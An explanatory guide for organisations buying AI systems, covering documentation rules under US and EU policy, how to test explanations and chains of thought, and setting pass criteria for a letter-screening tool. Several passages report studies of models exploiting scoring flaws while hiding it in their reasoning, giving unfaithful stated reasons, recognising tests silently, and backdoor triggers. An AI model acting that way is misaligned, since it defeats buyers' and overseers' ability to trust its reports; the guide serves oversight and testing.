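A buyer can find gaps and contradictions in a supplier's claims from documents alone, but cannot confirm that the claims are true of the system it received.

| Access | What a tester can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | Whether the claims are complete, consistent and relevant to the planned use | Whether they hold for the delivered system |
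| Queries to the deployed system | How often it errs on cases like those tested, within a margin that depends on their number | Why it errs, and which version gave the answers |
| Logs and configuration | Which version, prompts and thresholds produced the results, and whether live use matches the test | Whether the model has seen the test cases before |
| Weights and training data | Whether test cases were in the training data, and whether a stored copy gives the same results | How the system will do on next year's inputs |

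A buyer can measure an error rate mainly by querying the system. A tester with 1,000 well-labelled letters and an ordinary user account will learn more about the tool's recall than an expert who has the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) but no letters.

Query access has two weak points when the supplier hosts the system. The supplier receives every test letter the buyer sends, so a sealed test set may not stay secret for long. GSA's March draft barred contractors from using the government's test data to train or improve a model. A private buyer would need a similar term, plus a limit on how long the supplier keeps the letters. The supplier could also recognise test traffic and treat it better than normal traffic. Volkswagen did something like this with software that detected when a diesel car was undergoing an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.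 Few suppliers would go that far, but a buyer can make test letters harder to recognise by sending them from normal accounts, mixed in with live post.

Logs and configuration let a buyer detect a more mundane and probably more common problem, where the supplier demonstrated one set-up and delivered another. If the threshold for flagging a letter was 0.3 in the test and is 0.5 in service, a tester can find the change in the logs within minutes, but might need hundreds of letters to notice the lower recall using queries alone. Logs may also include a trace, which records the steps the system took to reach an output.

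The model's weights are worth asking for when the buyer fears behaviour that ordinary test samples wouldn't trigger, such as the tool switching off when it encounters a phrase that someone planted in training. Researchers can search for such behaviour much more thoroughly with the weights, though they can't yet rule it out. More practically, the weights let the buyer keep a working copy for any dispute over a latent defect.

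If a tool is built on an open-weight or fully open model, the buyer can download the base model and keep a copy without anyone's permission. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA's final clause defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are public but whose training code and data are not. A fully open model's architecture, code and datasets are also open to inspection. But if the supplier has trained the base model further, the public weights will differ from those in the tool.

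### What US policy requires: M-26-04

The main American rule on documents for language models is OMB memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (11 December 2025). It implements an executive order against "woke AI", so it is meant to establish whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, not whether it works well for a particular job.

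Federal agencies must request four things in every solicitation for a language model:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Agencies must also request information when a supplier has built the model into another product. OMB notes that vendors seldom produce all three kinds of card. A vendor could probably meet the whole list with web pages that it or the developer has already published. The list includes no raw test results, known-failure list, security report or safety case.

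An agency may ask for more if its planned use justifies it. OMB's examples include the system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, accuracy scores on clear and ambiguous questions, and information about training that took place abroad. Another example is asking a vendor that did not develop the model what it has added, such as classifiers, fine-tuning or filters. The benefits agency would find that answer valuable. But OMB wants any extra request to focus on matters directly relevant to the two principles, so an agency that wants the tool's misses on handwritten letters would do better to rely on M-25-22, the general memorandum on buying AI, and on its own contract.

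Under M-26-04, agencies should label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports termination for default if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. They may also use the disclosures to compare bids if the solicitation lists them as an evaluation factor.

The requirements apply to solicitations issued after the memorandum's date, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Where practicable, agencies should add the terms to existing contracts before exercising an option to extend them. The memorandum does not apply to models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence or to national security systems, though OMB encourages its use for those systems. It expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

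Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticised the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism seems right about the documents, because every item on the minimum list comes from the vendor or the developer, and OMB does not require anyone else to verify it. But M-25-22 separately requires agencies to evaluate the system regularly. The danger is that a busy contracting officer files the four items and treats the matter as closed.

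### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires much more documentation, but most of it is for regulators. Under the Act, the provider is the firm that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider of a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation covering most of the catalogue above: third-party models and tools, the origin and labelling of the data, dated and signed test reports, accuracy for particular groups of people, security measures and risk management. Small firms may use a simplified form. The provider must keep the file for ten years and show it to the authorities on request, but the Act does not give the buyer a right to see it.

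The buyer receives instructions for use, in which the provider must state the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and how the provider measured it, known circumstances that may create risks, the input data the system needs, and the measures for human oversight. A deployer has a legal duty to follow these instructions, so an EU buyer that accepts instructions it cannot follow has a regulatory problem as well as a practical one. Public buyers can obtain the rest of the documentation by contract. The EU model clauses for high-risk systems make the technical documentation part of the delivery.

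These duties do not bind suppliers yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A buyer who signs before then has to write the same requirements into its contract. Many buyers will still have to do so afterwards, because most systems are not high-risk. For example, a tool that decides who qualifies for a benefit is on the list, but one that only sorts letters by urgency may well not be.

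Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had to publish a summary of the training content and give firms that build on their models documentation of the model's capabilities and limits. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began. Free and open-source models are largely exempt. Developers owe the documentation to the integrator, not to the integrator's customer, but the integrator has less excuse to say that the developer won't tell it anything.

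### How much is it reasonable to ask?

Contracts often require a supplier to provide what it "reasonably" can, or to use "reasonable efforts" or "best efforts" to obtain it. American courts often give the last two phrases much the same meaning. Such wording postpones any argument over what the supplier must provide until the buyer asks for something specific and the supplier refuses.

Suppliers have good reasons to withhold some things. A model's weights may be worth more than the whole contract, and nobody can recall a leaked copy. A security report can help attackers exploit flaws that the supplier has not yet fixed. Training data may include personal records, or text that the developer's licence forbids it to share. OMB advises agencies to avoid compelling disclosure of weights where practicable. According to Crowell & Moring, GSA's June draft went further and expressly relieved contractors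 of any duty to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets, which the March draft had not done.

However, suppliers can use the exception for trade secrets to avoid most disclosure. A supplier might claim that its tool's misses on handwritten letters are a trade secret because competitors could benefit from knowing about them. A fairer rule would let the supplier withhold how it built the tool but require it to show how well the tool works. The agency doesn't need to know how the supplier achieved a recall of 97%, but it does need the individual results used to calculate that figure. System prompts are a harder case because they are part of the supplier's method and also control what the tool does. A supplier could let the buyer read them without keeping a copy.

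Showing documents to a buyer also doesn't make them public. GSA's March draft called for documents "under appropriate confidentiality protections" and barred the government from disclosing them unless the law specifically required it. US freedom of information law also exempts confidential commercial information. Refusing to share documents even on these terms is harder to justify, particularly if they contain test results.

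Resellers face a different problem because they may not have the information. OMB acknowledges that documents become scarcer the further a vendor is from the developer, and that a reseller depends on the developer's willingness to help. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, told GSA that contractors cannot audit the training decisions behind someone else's open-weight model. Its members build specialised products on such models because they cannot afford to train their own. PSC said the duties that the June draft would have passed down to open-weight developers were unworkable. A developer that has only published a model for download has no reason to answer questions from the customers of a company it has no dealings with.

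A reseller can still describe its own work, including which model it chose, what it added, how it tested the result and what went wrong. It can also state in writing which documents it requested from the developer but did not get. The buyer can then respond to each gap, for instance by running a larger test or narrowing the permitted use. Under GSA's final clause, contractors similarly show compliance partly through attestations from subcontractors and records of their own due diligence. An attestation is only a signed claim, but a firm that knowingly signs a false one to obtain federal money risks heavy penalties under the False Claims Act.

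Small buyers may know exactly what to ask for but, unlike GSA, lack the leverage to get it. Zava advises private firms, which can't assume they have GSA's bargaining power, to prioritize terms that tie a promised right to something the buyer can test. A town council buying a standard subscription will not get the supplier's training data and would not have the staff to examine it. It can ask for documents that already exist, which is all that GSA's March draft required of contractors. It can also buy jointly with other councils or ask a larger customer about its findings. It can often get query access without negotiating, by opening a trial account and testing the system on a few hundred of its own old letters, if it has the legal right to share them. For a small buyer, this testing is probably a better use of a week than reading a 100-page system card.

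Suppliers also bear the cost of producing documents, and the burden is heaviest for small ones. The Association for Competitive Technology wanted GSA's clause to depend on the amount and sensitivity of the data a model would process. The same approach suits document requests. A tool that determines how soon a suicidal person gets a reply needs a safety case, but one that drafts meeting notes hardly does.

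### Compromises when the supplier refuses

On-site inspection lets the buyer's expert read documents or run tests at the supplier's premises without taking copies. It suits prompts, source code and reports of unpatched security flaws. But the buyer leaves with only notes, which would be poor evidence in a dispute two years later. The parties can fix this by depositing a sealed copy of the inspected material with an escrow agent, a neutral firm that releases it only on agreed conditions. A buyer can preserve the accepted version of the model the same way.

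Redaction is cheaper and works well for test reports if the parties agree beforehand on what the supplier may remove. The supplier can remove names, details of an attack that still works, or a description of its training methods. If it removes the version number, the failures or the explanation of how it chose the test cases, the buyer can't use the report for acceptance.

The remaining compromise is an independent assessor, who sees the confidential material under an agreement with the supplier and reports conclusions to the buyer. This gives a small buyer expertise it could not otherwise afford, and several customers can share the cost. But the buyer then has to trust the assessor. An assessor picked and paid by the supplier has an interest in being hired again, so the choice should at least require the buyer's approval. The contract should also require the assessor to disclose what material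 the supplier withheld.

Few established standards exist for outside assessment of AI systems. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University tried to design a procedure that an outside assessor could follow from start to finish. They distinguish assurance from auditing, which they say looks mainly at a system's results after launch and tends to be punitive. Assurance, as they use the term, also covers the process that produced the system, can happen at any stage, and is meant to improve the system.

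The framework has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage of the system's life. The assessor then interviews those people using prepared questions for each role, from managers and developers to end users and affected communities. Next, the assessor uses a maturity matrix, a rubric of good practice, to grade both the process and outcomes such as the data, models and experimental results. The last part is a template for a report with recommendations.

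The researchers tried the framework on two working systems, a tool that tags business documents in a large private company and one that allocates housing assistance in a public agency. They interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. The researchers report early evidence that the framework is sound, usable in different organisations and effective for finding problems specific to each system. The trials also suggested that assessors need flexibility in how they apply the framework, and that the timing of an assessment matters.

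This evidence is encouraging but thin. The framework's designers ran the trials, so the study does not show whether ordinary assessors would find the same problems, or whether two assessors would agree. The experts judged how useful the framework seemed without having applied it to these systems. The team also did not try to show that a better process leads to a better system, which they say would take long-term studies across many fields.

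The framework is also an imperfect fit for acceptance, because a buyer has to decide whether to take a delivery, while an assurance report grades maturity and recommends improvements. A supplier could have excellent procedures and still deliver a letter tool with a recall of 90%. The assessor is more useful before acceptance, while the supplier can still relabel data or collect more handwritten letters cheaply, but the buyer has that option only if it secures the assessor's access in the original contract. It can then use the report to decide what to test, and its own acceptance criteria to decide whether the system passes.

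## What explanations can a buyer demand?

Contracts often require a system to be "explainable" without specifying what the supplier must explain or who needs to understand it. A clerk at the benefits agency wants to know which part of a flagged letter to read first, while an investigator wants to reconstruct why a letter went unread in March. The agency may also owe an explanation to the person who wrote the letter. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer could demand to know how the credit firm had actually used their data, and that providing only the formula was not enough. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough.

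Suppliers sell four different things as explanation, and buyers cannot substitute one for another.

### What each kind consists of

The supplier's engineers can describe in writing how they built the system. GSA's March draft, for instance, let the government ask for existing documents on a system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". Such a description is evidence about the design, but it is the same for every letter, so it cannot explain why the tool passed over a particular one.

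An importance score estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Suppose the letter tool gives a letter an urgency score of 85 out of 100. Without the word "eviction" the score would be 15, without "Friday" it would be 45, and without either it would be 5. SHAP, a popular method from 2017, adds the words in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. "Eviction" adds 40 points if it comes first (from 5 to 45) and 70 if it comes second (from 15 to 85), so its importance is 55. "Friday" adds 10 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its importance is 25.

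The two values add up to the whole 80-point difference, which is part of the method's appeal. But the clerk cannot tell from them what would happen if a word were missing. Removing "Friday" alone would take the letter below the threshold, although "Friday" has less than half the importance of "eviction". A real letter has too many words for SHAP to try every order, so it has to estimate the averages from a sample. Other methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input, and often display the result as a heat map.

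Stated reasoning is text in which a language model gives reasons for its answer. The model generates this text as it does any other, by predicting what is likely to come next. Reasons written after the answer cannot have influenced it. "Reasoning models" first write out their working, called a chain of thought, and then generate the answer with that text as part of the input. The working can therefore affect the answer, but it may not include everything that did. Some developers show customers only a summary of the working, which can omit more.

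The last kind, a trace, is a log of each search, tool call and handover to another model, recorded by ordinary software around the model. A trace can show that a step took place, but not why the model responded to it as it did. Sometimes an investigator doesn't need to know why, for example if the trace shows that the tool received only the first page of a three-page letter.

### Do importance scores reflect the model?

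Researchers tested importance scores mostly on image classifiers, and the early results were poor. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the heat maps before and after. A map that reflects what the model has learned should change substantially. Some methods passed, but two popular ones produced nearly the same map even with much of the network randomized. Those maps had looked convincing because they mainly traced the edges of objects.

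Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) deleted the pixels that each explanation method ranked as most important, retrained the model without them, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Several widely used methods did no better than picking pixels at random. This is partly because images contain a lot of redundant information. When they deleted 90% of the pixels at random, the retrained model still classified about 64% of a standard set of photographs correctly, compared with 77% before.

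A dishonest supplier can also rig the scores. SHAP and a similar method, LIME, work by feeding the model artificial variations of a real case. Dylan Slack and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that judged real people by race alone, but switched to a rule based on a harmless feature when its input looked like one of these variations. In many of their tests, SHAP and LIME then ranked the harmless feature first and race lower or not at all.

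Later work suggests that better engineering will not fully solve the problem. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and a leading gradient method can do no better than guessing whether changing an input would raise or lower the output. They recommend deciding what to find out and then querying the model repeatedly. For the letter tool, this means changing the word and running the letter again, which needs only a user account.

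### Does stated reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Stated reasoning is harder to check because it reads like an honest account. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave two language models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. In their explanations, the models justified the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

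Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied a similar test to models that write out their working. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the working mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Further training on hard problems, which should reward useful working, raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

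In a second experiment, the team trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn full marks for a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

These models are now old, and planted hints are artificial. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting hints. They asked whether one thing was bigger or later than another, then reversed the question, and looked for models that consistently gave contradictory answers with a plausible argument for each. They found this in 13% of the question pairs for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. A buyer could conclude from one study that a model's reasoning is mostly incomplete and from the other that the same model almost never rationalises. The studies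 measure different things, since a model may leave out an influence without contradicting itself.

Whether a chain of thought reveals an influence also depends on the type of influence. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint experiment with clues that a model could use only after working through several steps, and the chains of thought nearly always revealed the clue. A model can follow a professor's note without writing anything, but it has to write down what it cannot work out otherwise. Sorting letters is easy for a modern language model, so its stated reasons are probably less reliable, as with the professor's note. Its reasoning about a complicated eligibility decision may be more informative.

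OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, found that current models are bad at following instructions to write their reasoning in particular ways. This offers some reassurance about deliberate concealment, because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request will presumably find it hard to disguise it. But most of the omissions in the hint experiments could occur without any intention to hide.

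The visible reasoning may also shrink. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in readable text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. A buyer who accepts a system partly because staff can read its reasoning could lose that benefit at the next model update, even if the error rate falls.

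### Can anyone read the model directly?

Interpretability researchers try to avoid relying on a model's own account by studying the numbers inside it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of Anthropic's tools for this. One language model describes a snapshot of those numbers in text, and a second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding. If the second model succeeds, the description must carry information about the numbers.

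The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable, although the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative during training. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It helped to reveal cases in which the model appeared to recognise a test without saying so in its output, and the auditors corroborated their findings with independent methods. Because descriptions need corroboration, a buyer can make only limited use of one on its own.

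Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, because this had proved difficult. The team would focus instead on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic is using such tools to build monitors for its live systems, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described a similar change at another research team, which now judges its methods by how they perform on tasks with measurable results.

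A supplier that offers a view of the model's internals as proof of safety is claiming more than Anthropic does for its own models. The tools that provide this view also require access to those internals, so only the developer can run them on a closed model, and the buyer receives a report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released versions for several open models, and a well-equipped buyer or assessor could run these versions independently.

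### What a trace can show, and the GSA clause

Traces are less ambitious and often more useful. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigated why a newer coding model, GPT-5.1 Codex, scored worse than its predecessor on tasks done by typing commands into a computer. The gap was 11.4 percentage points in Transluce's own runs. Comparing traces took less than an hour and pointed to timeouts as the cause. The new model ran out of time in 49% of runs and the old one in 29%, and the instructions did not mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher.

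That last comparison leaves out the slowest tasks, so it does not prove that the newer model is better overall. But a buyer who saw only the scores might have rejected the newer model, while reading the traces would have shown them that they should change the time limit or the instructions and test again.

GSA's clause for language models, in force since October 2026, entitles federal buyers to some of this information. According to Zava, contractors that supply agentic systems, which carry out several steps on their own, must summarize the recorded intermediate actions, model choices, retrieved sources and any access by human reviewers. The government must be able to obtain the summary through a documented software interface, with an audit trail for administrators. GSA states in the clause that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

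This disclaimer is sensible, and it should stop an agency from treating the summary as more than a log. But the duty is weaker than it looks. It covers these functions only as far as the system performs and records them, so a contractor whose system records little can provide only a thin summary. If a capability is missing when the government awards the contract, the contractor may provide an interim substitute and use best efforts to develop the missing capability. An agency that needs particular records therefore has to list them in its order. Zava suggests requesting one summary during the pilot and checking it for gaps.

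In its March draft, GSA asked for direct links to the sources a system had retrieved and relevant excerpts from them, which a reviewer can check in minutes. It also asked for the rationale behind each choice of model. If a language model makes that choice, the rationale has the same weaknesses as any other stated reasoning a model generates.

The draft that followed in June drew criticism from both sides. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, one objection at a public session in July was that summaries alone could create a false sense of security, and that full reasoning traces would be more useful to buyers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement extended its complaint about uncooperative developers to intermediate steps. But an integrator's own software performs most searches and tool calls, so the integrator can log them without anyone's permission. The coalition's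 objection is stronger for a model's chain of thought, which the developer may refuse to release.

The benefits agency would gain little from the clause. A tool that sends each letter to one model and gets back one verdict has almost no intermediate steps, and its trace would contain only the input, the model version and the output.

### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Even a faithful explanation is of limited use if the person reading it still accepts wrong answers. In a series of experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some could see how the model calculated its estimate, and others saw only the result. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing when the model had made a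 large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because there was too much information to take in.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with advice from an AI model about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no gain over showing how confident the model was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

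Trained professionals can also fail to detect a faulty model from its explanations. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly on their own. A sound AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps as explanations. Deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray should have exposed the bias, but accuracy was still 9.1 points below the clinicians' unaided level. The 2.2-point improvement could have been due to chance.

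Explanations can help when they make an AI's answers easier to check. In a study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people solving hard mazes with an AI's help relied less on its wrong answers if the explanation let them verify the route quickly. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 308 people who answered questions using a language model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on the wrong ones when the response linked to sources or the explanation contradicted itself.

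For the agency, this favours a tool that highlights the sentence "the bailiffs come on Friday" over one that writes a paragraph about why the letter seems urgent. Neither helps much with urgent letters that the tool misses, because clerks see explanations only for flagged letters. An explanation can save a clerk a few minutes on a false alarm, but the suicide letter stays at the bottom of the pile. Staff need to read a random sample of unflagged letters to find the misses.

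### Interpretable models or tested performance?

Some researchers want buyers to refuse opaque models for high-stakes decisions because explanations of them are so unreliable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that an explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, since an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. She wants buyers to use models simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short list of rules or a points score. Rudin also disputes that such models are less accurate when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age and income. Three short rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

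Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) provided perhaps the best case for this view. Their model for predicting death from pneumonia had learned that asthma lowers the risk. In the hospital records, patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. A system that used this rule to send such patients home could have killed some of them. The researchers found the rule because the model was readable. The rule would have looked correct in a test on held-out records from the same hospitals.

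The opposing view is that buyers should judge systems by results. The ethicist Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good evidence that it did. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) called the hope for explanations of individual medical decisions false and recommended thorough validation instead. The apartment experiments also suggest that a readable model can make its users less alert.

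*Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) rejects this trade of scrutiny for capability, at least for advanced AI, arguing that nobody can be held to account for a system that nobody can monitor. The objection is serious when a public body has to defend individual decisions in court, but it matters less when the system only changes the order in which people read incoming post.

Both camps are right about some purchases. Aspirin was tested in trials on the patients who would take it, whereas an acceptance test on old records may contain the same distortion as the training data. If the system's output changes who gets care, money or freedom, and the inputs fit in a table, an interpretable model is probably the better choice. The buyer can require bidders to submit one as a baseline and pay for an opaque model only if it clearly beats the baseline on a sealed test set. Specialists should read the interpretable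 model's rules whichever model the buyer chooses, because they may reveal a problem in the data that affects both.

Insisting on a readable model usually sacrifices more accuracy when the system handles letters, photographs or speech. If a word-weighing tool had a recall of 90% and a language model 96%, the agency would miss 300 more of its 5,000 urgent letters each year by choosing the readable tool. Few of those 300 people would think its readability justified missing their letters. The agency should choose the language model and put its effort into testing.

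### Requirements a buyer can test

A good acceptance criterion for explanations specifies what someone must be able to do with the explanation, or what must happen to the output if the explanation is true. A criterion such as "The system shall explain its decisions" is useless because any text would satisfy it.

A planted-error test measures whether explanations help reviewers catch the tool's mistakes. The agency assembles 200 letters, including 60 that the tool gets wrong, and randomly assigns half its reviewers to see only the verdicts and half to see the explanations as well. The criterion might be that the second group catches at least 15 percentage points more of the errors, overturns no more of the correct verdicts and takes no longer. The agency should cause the errors by altering the input, for example by dropping a page or blurring a scan. If it only changed the verdict on the screen,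 the explanation would still support the original verdict, and reviewers would spot the mismatch too easily. The test will probably still overstate the benefit of explanations, since people look harder when 30% of verdicts are wrong than when 3% are.

To test whether a stated reason is real, the buyer can remove it. For each flagged letter, the tool cites the passage that made the letter urgent. The tester deletes that passage and reruns the letter, then restores it, deletes a different passage of the same length and reruns it again. The measure is

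effect = (share of verdicts that change without the cited passage) − (share that change without the other passage).

If 150 of 200 verdicts change in the first case and 16 in the second, the effect is 75% − 8% = 67 percentage points, and the cited passages clearly matter. If the shares were 40% and 35%, the passages would have little to do with the verdicts. Subtracting the second share also removes most of the random variation between runs. The test can be unfair to the tool when a letter gives the same reason twice, or when a deletion leaves nonsense behind. Rewriting a passage is often better than deleting it. For example, "we must leave on Friday" can be changed to "we had to leave in 2019" wherever it occurs.

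The removal test cannot reveal a reason that the tool left out. To find one, the buyer can adapt Anthropic's hint experiment. The tester takes 400 non-urgent letters that the tool has not flagged and adds something that should make no difference, such as a law firm's letterhead. Suppose the tool now flags 40 of them but gives the letterhead as a reason for only 10. The tool is then at fault both for favouring people with lawyers and for leaving the letterhead out of its reasons three times out of four.

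If the contract includes importance scores, they need a separate check. The supplier can run the scoring method on a copy of the model with scrambled weights while the buyer's witness watches. If the scores hardly change, the buyer shouldn't pay for them.

Traces are the easiest to test because the buyer can set up cases where it knows what the trace should show. It can run 50 cases using a document store on its own server, which logs every file the system fetches, and require the traces to match the log. It should also disconnect a source halfway through and check that the trace records the failure. Some systems continue without the missing source, and a trace that omitted this would mislead an investigator.

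If a tool meets its recall criterion but fails all of these tests, the agency can accept it at a lower price and not show clerks the explanations, which would mainly make wrong verdicts more convincing.

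## How are pass criteria chosen?

A buyer can derive pass criteria from how it intends to use the system. It lists the harms the system could cause, chooses a measure for each, decides what to compare the system with, and then sets a threshold. A buyer that skips these steps and asks for "95% accuracy" could accept a letter-screening tool that never flags anything, because such a tool is 95% accurate if only 5% of letters need flagging.

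### From harms to thresholds

The worst harm the benefits agency's tool could cause is that someone in danger waits weeks for help because the tool missed their letter. The agency can track this risk with the miss rate, the share of urgent letters that the tool does not flag. Flagging too many letters also does harm, because clerks waste time on routine ones and may start to skim. The false-alarm rate, the share of non-urgent letters that the tool flags, is a suitable measure of this. Precision, the share of flagged letters that are urgent, is less suitable because it falls when urgent letters become rarer, which is not the supplier's fault.

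The obvious comparison is with the clerks, who miss 4% of urgent letters. The agency should measure their miss rate on the same letters it will use to test the tool, and have a separate panel decide which of those letters are urgent. If the clerks' past decisions count as the right answers, the clerks will score 100% by definition and no tool can beat them. When a new system replaces older software, the buyer can compare the two, though a system can beat poor software and still perform badly. Some harms need an absolute limit instead, either because the law sets one or because nobody does the job today and there is no existing performance to compare with.

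A limit of 4% would let the tool miss 200 letters a year, as many as the clerks miss now. That may be good enough if the tool is much faster. But different clerks make different mistakes, whereas the tool may make the same mistake on every letter of a certain kind. Clerks will also wrongly dismiss some of the urgent letters it flags. The agency therefore has reason to require a lower miss rate than the clerks have now. Suppose it sets the limit at 2%, or at most 100 missed letters a year.

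Suppose it also allows a false-alarm rate of 10%. The tool could then flag 9,500 of the 95,000 letters a year that are not urgent. Adding the 4,900 urgent letters it catches makes 14,400 flags. Its precision would be 4,900 / 14,400, or about 34%, so roughly two of every three flagged letters would be routine.

Whether staff could handle these flags depends on how long each false alarm takes to dismiss. Spread over 250 working days a year, the flags come to about 58 a day, 38 of them needless. At three minutes each, the needless flags would take a clerk 475 hours a year, less than a third of one person's working time. If the clerk has to open the case file and phone the writer, which might take 20 minutes, they would take nearly 3,200 hours, or about two full-time staff. The agency should time a few dozen of these checks before it agrees to the 10% rate. The same rate would be unworkable for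 DWP's message tool, which would produce nearly 200,000 needless flags a month.

The supplier can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose it could also set the tool to miss only 1% of urgent letters, at a false-alarm rate of 25%. The agency would miss 50 fewer urgent letters a year but get 14,250 more false alarms, or 285 for each extra urgent letter caught. At three minutes per false alarm, that is about 14 hours of a clerk's time per letter caught. No formula can determine whether this is worthwhile, but a manager can judge it when the trade-off is stated in hours per letter. The answer depends partly on what the clerks would otherwise do with that time, which might include replying to urgent letters.

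The agency's full list might look like this:

| Harm | Measure | Comparison | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent letters wait | Miss rate | Clerks, 4% | At most 2% |
| Clerks waste time | False-alarm rate | Staff time available | At most 10% |
| Some groups get worse service | Miss rate in each listed group | Clerks | At most 4% |
| Poor scans hide urgent letters | Miss rate on blurred copies | Clerks on the same copies | At most 3% |
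| Someone jumps the queue | Planted instructions that change a verdict | Absolute limit | None in 300 attempts |
| A letter vanishes | Letters that reach no queue | Absolute limit | None in the whole test |
| Help comes late | Time to sort 95% of letters | Current delay | One hour from scanning |
| The tool costs too much | Cost per letter, including clerks' time | Current cost | None, but a lower cost earns a higher score |

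### Gates and scores

Most rows in this table are gates, meaning the tool must pass each one regardless of its results on the others. Alenezi likewise defines a system as acceptable only if every measure meets its own threshold. The alternative is to combine the measures into a weighted score, so that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

A weighted score can let a gain on one measure offset a serious loss on another. Suppose the agency gives 60% of the weight to recall and 40% to the share of routine letters that the tool does not flag. A tool with 98% recall that leaves 90% of routine letters unflagged scores 94.8. A rival with 92% and 99.5% scores 95.0 and ranks higher, although it would miss 400 urgent letters a year instead of 100. In *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, Liang (2026) opposes a single score for the same reason,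 giving the example of a customer-support assistant whose answers become more complete while it leaks sensitive data.

Once a system has passed its gates, the agency might use scores to choose between two acceptable tools or to set a bonus for low cost. Too many gates are a problem because a good system can fail any of them by chance. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of ten unrelated gates has only about a 60% chance of passing them all.

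A hard gate means that a single failure is enough to reject the system. This makes sense when the failure is intolerable and good design can prevent it. Ordinary software around the model can ensure that every letter reaches some queue, so the agency can reasonably require that no letters are lost. A hard gate on missed urgent letters, however, would reject every tool on the market. The criterion must also state the number of cases, since a system that fails once in 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of passing a 100-case test.

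### Beyond average accuracy

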